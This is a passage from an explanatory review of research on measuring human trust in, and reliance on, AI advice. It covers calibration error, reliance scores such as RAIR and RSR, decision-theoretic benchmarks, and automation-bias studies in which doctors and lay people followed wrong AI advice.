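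Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted the assistant in general, while Choudhury and colleagues asked 68 participants about their trust in each recommendation as they judged 21 fictional patient cases. In one of the two series of cases, average trust reached 5.4 out of 7 by the fourth recommendation and fell to 3.6 at the fifth, which was the first wrong one. Participants gave this rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so something about the case or the advice had already made them doubt it. A single questionnaire at the end would not have recorded this drop. The general trust in AI that participants reported beforehand did not clearly predict their trust in individual recommendations after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as participants' intention to use AI.

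Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways for software to estimate a person's trust without asking, using information such as how often the assistant had recently been right. In sessions that they had not used to develop the methods, the estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust that people reported, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The methods were also poor at identifying when trust was very high or very low.

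### How people judge trustworthiness

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how a person arrives at a trust rating, which the rating itself does not show. People cannot directly see how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, a company logo or a wrong answer. The model adapts psychological research on how people judge each other, for example by concluding that a stranger who talks a lot is extraverted.

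An accurate judgement depends on four things. For example, a family doctor may want to know whether a skin cancer tool will work for a patient with dark skin.

- **Relevance:** the tool's error rate on dark skin is a relevant cue, while the fame of the company that made it is a much weaker one.
- **Availability:** the company may have published only the tool's overall accuracy.
- **Detection:** the figure may be available in an appendix that the doctor never opens.
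- **Utilisation:** she may read the figure but give more weight to three good results she saw last week.

The last mistake seems common. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence lay people more than the results of large-scale tests do.

Each failure calls for a different remedy. The company could publish the missing figure or display it beside the result, or the hospital could train the doctor to interpret it. If the figure does not exist, the doctor may use every available cue sensibly and still trust the tool too much. Schlicker and colleagues would call her judgement justified but inaccurate, and training would not correct it.

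People also apply different standards. A novice might find a system with 85% accuracy good enough because it beats his own judgement, while an expert might require 95%. Two people can therefore know the same facts about a system and reasonably give it different ratings.

Judgements also spread from person to person. A developer tests a system and reports its accuracy, a certifier uses the report to award a label, a manager sees the label and buys the system, and a doctor sees that her colleagues are happy with it. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, the certifier may never learn how often the system raises false alarms. The label also reflects the certifier's standards, which the doctor may not share. If 20 doctors on a ward all trust a tool because one respected colleague recommended it, their 20 high survey ratings are little more evidence about the tool than one rating would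 be.

Schlicker and colleagues built this theoretical model from earlier findings and did not test it as a whole. It is most useful as a list of possible reasons why a person's trust does not match a system's trustworthiness.

### Calibration error

To say how far trust and trustworthiness are apart, researchers need to express both in the same units. One way is to compare the reliability a person expects with the reliability the system achieves:

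calibration error = expected reliability − actual reliability.

A positive result means that the person expects too much, and a negative result means that she expects too little. (Engineers use the same term for the gap between an AI system's stated confidence and its accuracy.)

An average can hide large errors. Suppose a doctor expects a system to be right 90% of the time, and it is right 90% of the time over 1,000 cases. But 100 of those cases involve a group of patients for whom it is right only 60% of the time.

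| Cases | Number | Correct | Actual reliability | Expected reliability | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the system handles badly | 100 | 60 | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| All other patients | 900 | 840 | 93.3% | 90% | −3.3 points |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The doctor's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but for the patients in the first row, she thinks one answer in ten is wrong when four in ten are. These patients make up a tenth of the cases and account for 40 of the system's 100 errors, so her doubt would be most useful for them.

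Liebherr and colleagues call trust in a system calibrated only if it matches the system's trustworthiness for every user and in every scenario, so this kind of average does not meet their definition. A hospital could not check that completely, but it could compare the system's expected and actual reliability for groups of concern, such as patients unlike those in the training data.

Standard questionnaires cannot show how accurate a person expects a system to be. A trust score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so researchers cannot compare it with the system's actual accuracy. It would be better to ask how many of the next 100 similar cases the person expects the system to get right. Some evidence suggests that people answer this kind of question more accurately. In one experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*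 (2026), participants' estimates of how often human advisors made mistakes tracked the advisors' records, but their ratings of the advisors' reliability did not.

Most studies of calibration compare how much people trust a better system and a worse one. According to Liebherr and colleagues, this is the easiest method, but it shows only whether trust moves in the right direction. People could trust the worse system less and still trust it far too much.

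### Do trust ratings predict behaviour?

Srinivasan and Thomason found that people's trust in a simulated assistant was strongly related to whether they then followed its advice. In their judge-advisor experiment, 60 lay people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed written cases, and participants learned the correct answer before each trust rating. The researchers analyzed only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the assistant's. Across the three versions of the experiment, trust had correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance (following wrong advice) and −0.90 to −0.74 with under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

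These figures are high partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They pooled all participants' decisions, binned them by trust rating, and computed one rate of over-reliance and one of under-reliance for each bin. A scale from 0 to 10 allows only 11 bins, so each correlation describes at most 11 averages rather than hundreds of separate decisions. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and between cases.

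A made-up example shows how much binning can raise a correlation. Suppose the chance that people switch to the AI's answer rises steadily from 25% at a trust rating of 0 to 75% at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating. With enough decisions, the binned averages would lie on a straight line, giving a correlation of 1, while the correlation across individual decisions would be only about 0.32. Both figures would be correct, but the first describes the average trend and the second shows how poorly a rating predicts any one decision. Pooling decisions from different people also hides whether people follow more advice when their own trust rises or whether generally trusting people follow more advice throughout.

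The relationship looks weaker when the data are not binned. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the correlation between participants' trust and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. But the three groups for which the study gives separate figures saw different explanations or none, and within each group the correlation was negative. The overall correlation can still be positive if the groups with higher average trust also followed more advice on average. If so, it is weak evidence of whether a more trusting person follows more advice than someone else who saw the same display.

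People can also doubt advice and still take it. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones on the seven-point scale, but they accepted half of the wrong ones. This may be partly because accepting advice is a yes-or-no decision, so a nurse whose trust falls from 6 to 5 may still accept it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a more extreme result, which this cannot easily explain. Its participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. A hospital that saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that its staff would reject the assistant's wrong advice.

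### Is a rise in trust a success?

Developers often present higher trust or confidence as a benefit of a new system. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, which predicts the risk of death for kidney patients and of premature birth in pregnancy, and shows what its predictions are based on. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the records. Their average confidence in their own assessments was 3.71 out of 5 with AICare and 3.29 with the ordinary summary, a statistically significant difference.

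Accuracy did not rise significantly. Zhu and colleagues could compare it for only eight of the clinicians, who were right in 25 of 40 cases (62.5%) without AICare and 29 of 40 (72.5%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The study is too small to show whether AICare improves accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified. The three junior clinicians in this comparison were right in 11 of 15 cases without the system and 9 of 15 with it. These are also far too few cases to support a conclusion, but a larger study should test whether juniors become more confident without becoming more accurate.

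The study did not find a rise in trust either. Clinicians filled in the Jian scale only once, after using AICare, so there was no earlier score to compare with their average of 5.18 out of 7. Confidence in one's own assessment also differs from trust in the system. One chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", and a doctor who works that way could become more confident in her diagnosis because she found a mistake in the system's reasoning.

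Even a real rise in trust can do harm. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A general increase in trust is therefore likely to help people who use a system much better than they are and harm people who use a worse one, but it does not make either group better at telling which answers are wrong.

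A company can also raise trust without improving its system. Schlicker and colleagues note that a more human-like design can increase trust, although any system can have such a design regardless of how well it works. A hospital that chose between products by their trust scores would reward companies for doing this.

Trust scores are still useful alongside evidence about the system. Low trust in an accurate tool may explain why doctors ignore it, and a sudden fall in trust may be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose an update reduces a tool's accuracy from 90% to 80%. If the doctors notice, their trust should fall, but a hospital that aimed to raise trust would count this as a failure even though the doctors had judged the tool well.

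## How is reliance measured, and when is it appropriate?

Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers can count it. They calculate from judge-advisor experiments how often a person followed the advice and whether doing so helped. Researchers use many different scores, and whether a person looks careful or careless can depend on which score they use.

### The formulas

Suppose a doctor judges 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. She answers each case alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. Her first answer and the advice are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 5. Only her first answer is right in 15 cases, and only the advice is right in 20. Her accuracy without advice is therefore 75%, and the system's is 80%.

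They disagree in 35 cases. Of the 15 in which only she is right, she keeps her answer in 9 and switches to the wrong advice in 6. Of the 20 in which only the system is right, she switches in 16 and keeps her wrong answer in 4. She keeps her answer whenever they agree, so her final accuracy is 60 + 9 + 16 = 85%.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 87/100 = 87% |
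| Switch fraction | switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 22/35 = 63% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 25/35 = 71% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 9/15 = 0.60 |
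| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 4/80 = 5% |

The agreement fraction is the least informative of these measures. The doctor agreed with the system in 65 cases before she saw its advice, so she would have scored 65% even if she had ignored it. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only the cases where she initially disagreed, but it does not show whether she was right to switch.

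Researchers have not agreed on a denominator for over-reliance or under-reliance. The table divides by all cases of wrong advice, including the 5 in which the doctor made the same mistake on her own. Counting only the 15 cases in which the advice could have misled her gives an over-reliance rate of 6/15, or 40%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all 35 disagreements, which gives 17%. All three figures describe the same decisions, so a hospital comparing two products by their published over-reliance rates should check how each study calculated its rate.

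For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the system estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight on the advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 usually means she adopted it. The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't show direction, so moving away from the advice to 10% gives the same 0.25 as moving towards it to 30%. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them (a weight of 0.5) usually works best, so neither 0 nor 1 is ideal in general.

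### Can the user tell right advice from wrong?

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAIR and RSR to separate two abilities that overall accuracy combines: accepting a correction when one is wrong, and keeping one's own answer when it is right. A perfect user would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

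Neither score means much without the other, because someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. In the example, always following the advice gives 80% accuracy and never following it gives 75%.

It is more revealing to compare the first doctor with one who switches at random. Suppose the random switcher has the same 35 disagreements and also switches in 22 of them. On average, she keeps 5.6 of her 15 right answers and adopts 12.6 of the 20 corrections, so her expected accuracy is about 78%. Her switch fraction is the same as the first doctor's, but she would be more accurate if she always followed the system.

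Unlike the second doctor, the first switched to correct advice 80% of the time and to wrong advice only 40% of the time. This gap of 40 percentage points equals RAIR + RSR − 1. It is zero for anyone who always switches, never switches or switches at random. A large gap does not prove that the doctor can judge the advice itself, because she could also produce one by switching whenever she was unsure of her own answer. Recognizing when she may be wrong is still a useful part of competence.

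The gap changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's prediction, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it.

| Group | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
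| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

The first group rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time (its RSR) and right advice 70.4% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a simpler explanation is that people usually stuck to their first answer, whatever the AI's advice. The gap between the two rates was larger with highlighted words, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase could be chance.

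Combined scores can hide the same problem. If most advice is right, a combined score can rise simply because people follow more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

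Reporting only one of the two scores is also risky. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. If only RAIR had been measured, the examples would have looked like a success.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

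Raees and Papangelis chose 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 involved novices. Researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance (accepting bad advice), which 13 of the studies measured, than to under-reliance (rejecting good advice), which only 8 measured.

The review finds three competing views of what to count when measuring reliance. Ten studies take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. When a person answers both before and after seeing the advice, each case falls into one of eight patterns, and a pattern's label depends on the view.

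| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
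| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer, so it works even when nobody recorded the user's first answer, as with a sepsis alert. However, it counts right answers the user already had as benefits of the system, and mistakes she would have made anyway as results of her reliance.

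In their appropriateness view, Schemmer and colleagues count only the four patterns in which only the user or only the system is right at first. They argue that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system or on her own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between a person who was led into a mistake by the AI's advice and a person who could not have solved the case alone.

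Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. It labels all eight patterns, but its vocabulary is confusing. A user who correctly accepts a correction shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would say she did what she should.

For the doctor in the example, the views differ on how to treat the 5 cases in which she and the system were both wrong. The appropriateness view leaves them out, which makes sense if the question is how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. But the system's agreement can also do harm, since it may have reassured her about some scans that she might otherwise have looked at again. The usual experiment cannot detect this. Researchers would need a comparison group that takes a second look at each case without advice.

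Schemmer and colleagues also propose that reliance is appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. The doctor in the example meets this standard, with 85% accuracy with advice, compared with 75% for the doctor alone and 80% for the system alone. The participants in their own experiment did not meet it, because their accuracy with advice was not significantly different from their accuracy alone.

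### Why accurate systems are hard to study

Researchers can measure over-reliance only when the advice is wrong, and a good system seldom gives wrong advice. The number of wrong-advice cases needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²,

where *p* is the share of wrong advice that people accept, *m* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The researchers do not know *p* in advance, so they plan for the most demanding value, 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives about 96 cases.

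Collecting 96 cases of wrong advice takes 192 advised cases if half of the advice is wrong, and about 4,800 if 2% of it is wrong. At the 2% rate, a doctor who handles 20 advised cases a day would need 240 working days, or about a year, to produce one estimate of her over-reliance. RSR takes longer because it counts wrong advice only when the doctor's first answer was right. If her first answer is right three quarters of the time, she needs 6,400 cases.

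Measuring change is even harder. To estimate the difference between two dates to within 10 points, researchers need about 192 cases of wrong advice at each date, which means collecting 9,600 advised cases each time. A doctor with 20 advised cases a day would need about two years for each measurement, and their habits could change again in that time. A hospital can pool 100 doctors and collect the cases in a few days, but it then learns only the average, which could stay the same while some doctors become more careful and others less so. The margin of error would also be wider than 10 points if doctors differ a lot, because repeated decisions by one person are not independent.

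Experimenters usually solve the problem by giving more wrong advice. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, so 16 randomly chosen reviews would have included about two that it had misjudged. The researchers instead chose eight it had judged correctly and eight it had misjudged, which lowered its accuracy on the chosen reviews to 50%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 participants logic questions with AI advice that was right on four of every six. That still left only two pieces of wrong advice in each set of six, so a participant whose own first answer was also wrong both times had no RSR for that set.

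Such experiments may not predict how people treat a very accurate system. People who see an error in every third case have reason to stay alert, but they may stop checking if they see only one in fifty. This is less of a problem in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, because participants did not learn the AI's accuracy and got no feedback after two practice reviews. For the same reason, though, we can infer little from the results about doctors who have worked with a tool for years and know its record.

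Hospitals could also plant wrong advice in simulated cases, where no patient is at risk. Researchers would then know the right answer and could collect 96 errors in a few sessions spread over several doctors. But the doctors might be more suspicious than usual if they knew they were taking a test.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that measuring over-reliance becomes more important as systems become more capable, because their mistakes also become more convincing. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a user who accepts everything makes mistakes in only 2%, so whether they are right depends on the stakes. Two wrong film recommendations in 100 are harmless, but a 2% error rate over a million diagnoses means 20,000 wrong ones, and a doctor's main contribution may be to catch some of them.

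### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Every score that sorts advice into right and wrong depends on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that it does not separate good judgement from good luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay. The loan officer follows the advice both times, but only one applicant repays. By the usual definition, her reliance was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although she had no way of telling them apart.

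Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow an AI's advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, given what she knows at the time. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow its advice when she is unsure. That choice is still right if the advice turns out to be the AI's one error in 100,000.

A decision-maker who knows only her own track record and the AI's does best by always following whichever is more accurate, and she can never outperform it. She does better if she can recognise the cases in which the AI is less reliable. Experienced photographers, for instance, override automatic exposure in snow because they know it is inaccurate there. The advice itself can also indicate when to rely on it. If a system almost never raises a false alarm but often misses a disease, a doctor can accept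 its positive results and check its negative ones.

This helps settle a disagreement about users who accept all of a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis call that mere compliance. Under Fok and Weld's definition, it is appropriate if the system performs better than the user and nothing in the case hints that its advice is wrong. A user who ignores such hints is relying on the system too much, however accurate it is. Assessing her reliance therefore requires considering which hints she had.

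Fok and Weld also show that people can have perfect outcome-graded reliance and still make poor decisions. They imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let users see immediately whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate, both follow the AI when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves. Both rely on it perfectly, but Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%. A reliance score can therefore supplement, but not replace, a measure of how well people decide.

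### Comparing users with the best achievable decisions

A fair test would compare a user with someone who had the same information and used it as well as possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a calculation by defining an ideal user who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. The ideal user knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

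In the 100-case example, suppose the only useful clue is whether a scan is blurred. Of the 35 disagreements, 22 are on clear scans, where the system is right in 18 and the doctor in 4. The other 13 are on blurred scans, where the system is right in 2 and the doctor in 11. The ideal user follows the system on clear scans and the doctor on blurred ones, which gives 60 + 18 + 11 = 89 right answers. To get 95, the user would have to know in advance who was right in each of the 35 disagreements.

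Guo and colleagues compare four results:

- **The baseline** is the better of always following and never following the advice, which is 80 here.
- **The benchmark** is the ideal user's result, 89.
- **The restricted benchmark** is the best possible result for someone who follows the advice exactly as often as the real user does.
- **The actual result** is the real user's own, 85 for the doctor.

They then split the user's shortfall into two parts:

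reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. A combined loss of 100% means the user did no better than the baseline, and a higher one means she did worse.

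| User | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 85 | 0% | 44% |
| Switches in 22 disagreements at random | 78 | 0% | 121% |
| Always follows | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Never follows | 75 | 156% | 0% |

The doctor accepted 55% of the wrong advice, but she followed the system in 22 of the 35 disagreements, as often as the ideal user does. If she became more sceptical in general, she would reject more good advice along with the bad. She needs to learn that the system does badly on blurred scans.

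Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The remedy would be to tell people where the AI tends to fail rather than to give them a general warning to trust it less.

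The method can also show that an experiment gave participants little chance of outperforming the AI, however well they used its advice. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from the participants' first answers.

A third reanalysis looks at a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave a first answer before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have moved participants closer to the ideal rate of following the AI without helping them tell when to follow it.

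The calculation has an advantage over RAIR and RSR because it can give different errors different weights. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, but RAIR and RSR count each as one mistake. However, someone has to choose the weights, and patients may disagree about them.

The main practical difficulty is estimating, from the experiment's own data, how well the ideal user could have done. If every case is a unique text, the calculation can match each one to its known answer, which makes the ideal user look almost all-knowing and exaggerates what real users missed. Grouping similar cases gives a more cautious estimate. Guo and colleagues used the less cautious estimate for their main results and report that the cautious one supports the same conclusions. Their framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover a doctor who settles on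 a risk between her own estimate and the system's.

Later work examines which information people leave unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could still gain from each available clue after seeing what people decided. Designers could then write explanations that draw attention to clues that the AI uses well and people neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an AI's accuracy is usually the wrong measure of its value as an adviser, because that value depends on what the AI and the person know together. For example, a very accurate fracture-detection tool adds little if it detects only fractures that the doctor would have found anyway.

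### What the scores miss in clinical work

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) doubt that such scores capture what matters to clinicians. Their position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, describes four problems with judging medical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP), as they have done themselves.

Doctors often follow only part of a recommendation, such as accepting the suggested drug but halving the dose, and a score that allows only acceptance or rejection cannot record this. Experiments may also give the AI an unrealistic role. A clinician may consider advice carefully in a study, but it is useless if the hospital's software shows it after she has placed the order.

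The AI's task is usually only part of the doctor's. In an experiment, researchers may count a doctor as misled if she accepts a wrong diagnosis, but on a ward the same advice might prompt her to order a test that reveals the right one. Clinicians also use AI in ways its designers did not plan, such as showing a patient the AI's explanation or using it to justify a decision to a colleague, and a reliance score does not measure the value of these uses.

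A hospital needs to know both whether an AI tool is useful and whether its users catch its mistakes. A tool can save time and make conversations with patients easier while its users overlook most of its mistakes. Reliance scores are designed to detect this problem. If the mistakes are rare, they barely affect average outcomes, so a hospital that measured only overall benefit might not notice the problem until the tool got worse.

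Much of the criticism also concerns experimental design, which researchers can change. They could let doctors order tests after receiving the advice and score the final diagnosis, or record which parts of a recommendation a doctor accepts. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest similar improvements, such as asking radiologists to write their diagnosis in their own words. They do not want to abandon trust and reliance measures, and they agree that calibration is essential when lives depend on opaque systems that make mistakes. Their argument shows that reliance scores should not be treated as a measure of a tool's overall clinical value, but it does not show that a hospital can do without knowing how its doctors respond to wrong advice.

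Reliance is harder to measure with chatbots because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a conversation may have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. The user might take an argument from one reply, ignore its conclusion, and ask three more questions that she would not have thought of alone. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text remains in her final version, how the chatbot's influence builds from turn to turn, and whether she checks its sources.

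*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR. For such decisions, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at whether the person achieved her goal and how she fared, if necessary weeks later. They would call it over-reliance if she relied on the chatbot and did not get the outcome she wanted. This definition is open to Fok and Weld's objection about luck, because a person can take a job on excellent advice and lose it when the company fails, or follow careless advice and end up happy.

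## How often do people follow wrong advice, and why?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

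| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

These drops are larger than the harm done by the wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the table compares their results with good advice to their results with bad advice, and the good advice may have raised the figures in the first column. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings did not affect patients and that real systems are wrong far less often than the 12 times in 40 in this experiment. He concludes that the experiment shows that wrong advice can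 mislead radiologists, but not how much it does so in routine screening.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how these models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

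The physicians who received the errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them. Training did not prevent this effect, but the trial cannot show whether it made the effect smaller, because everyone had taken the course.

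### How much of the error comes from the advice?

Researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice to measure how much wrong advice harms people and how much right advice helps them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included such a group in experiments with 1,372 people, who solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. The other participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right on more than 37.5% of the puzzles (15/40), so people can accept a lot of wrong advice and still do better overall than they would alone.

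People sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Over-reliance on the advice can therefore explain only the 17-point difference, not the full 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance.

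Other published rates look low because of their denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. But the 560 include all the cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the 7% is not comparable with the rates above.

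An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), also reported 29 changes from wrong to right, fewer than the 38 harmful ones. The experts' average error still fell with AI, presumably because many estimates moved closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

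Most experiments on advice measure only whether the final answer is right, although sometimes the best response is to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

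In the first experiment, participants said "I don't know" or left the answer blank for 36% of questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The AI tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with access to it.

The next three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The third experiment reminded them of these stakes at every question, and the fourth showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

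| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants were more confident with AI even though they were less accurate. In the second experiment, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and when no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

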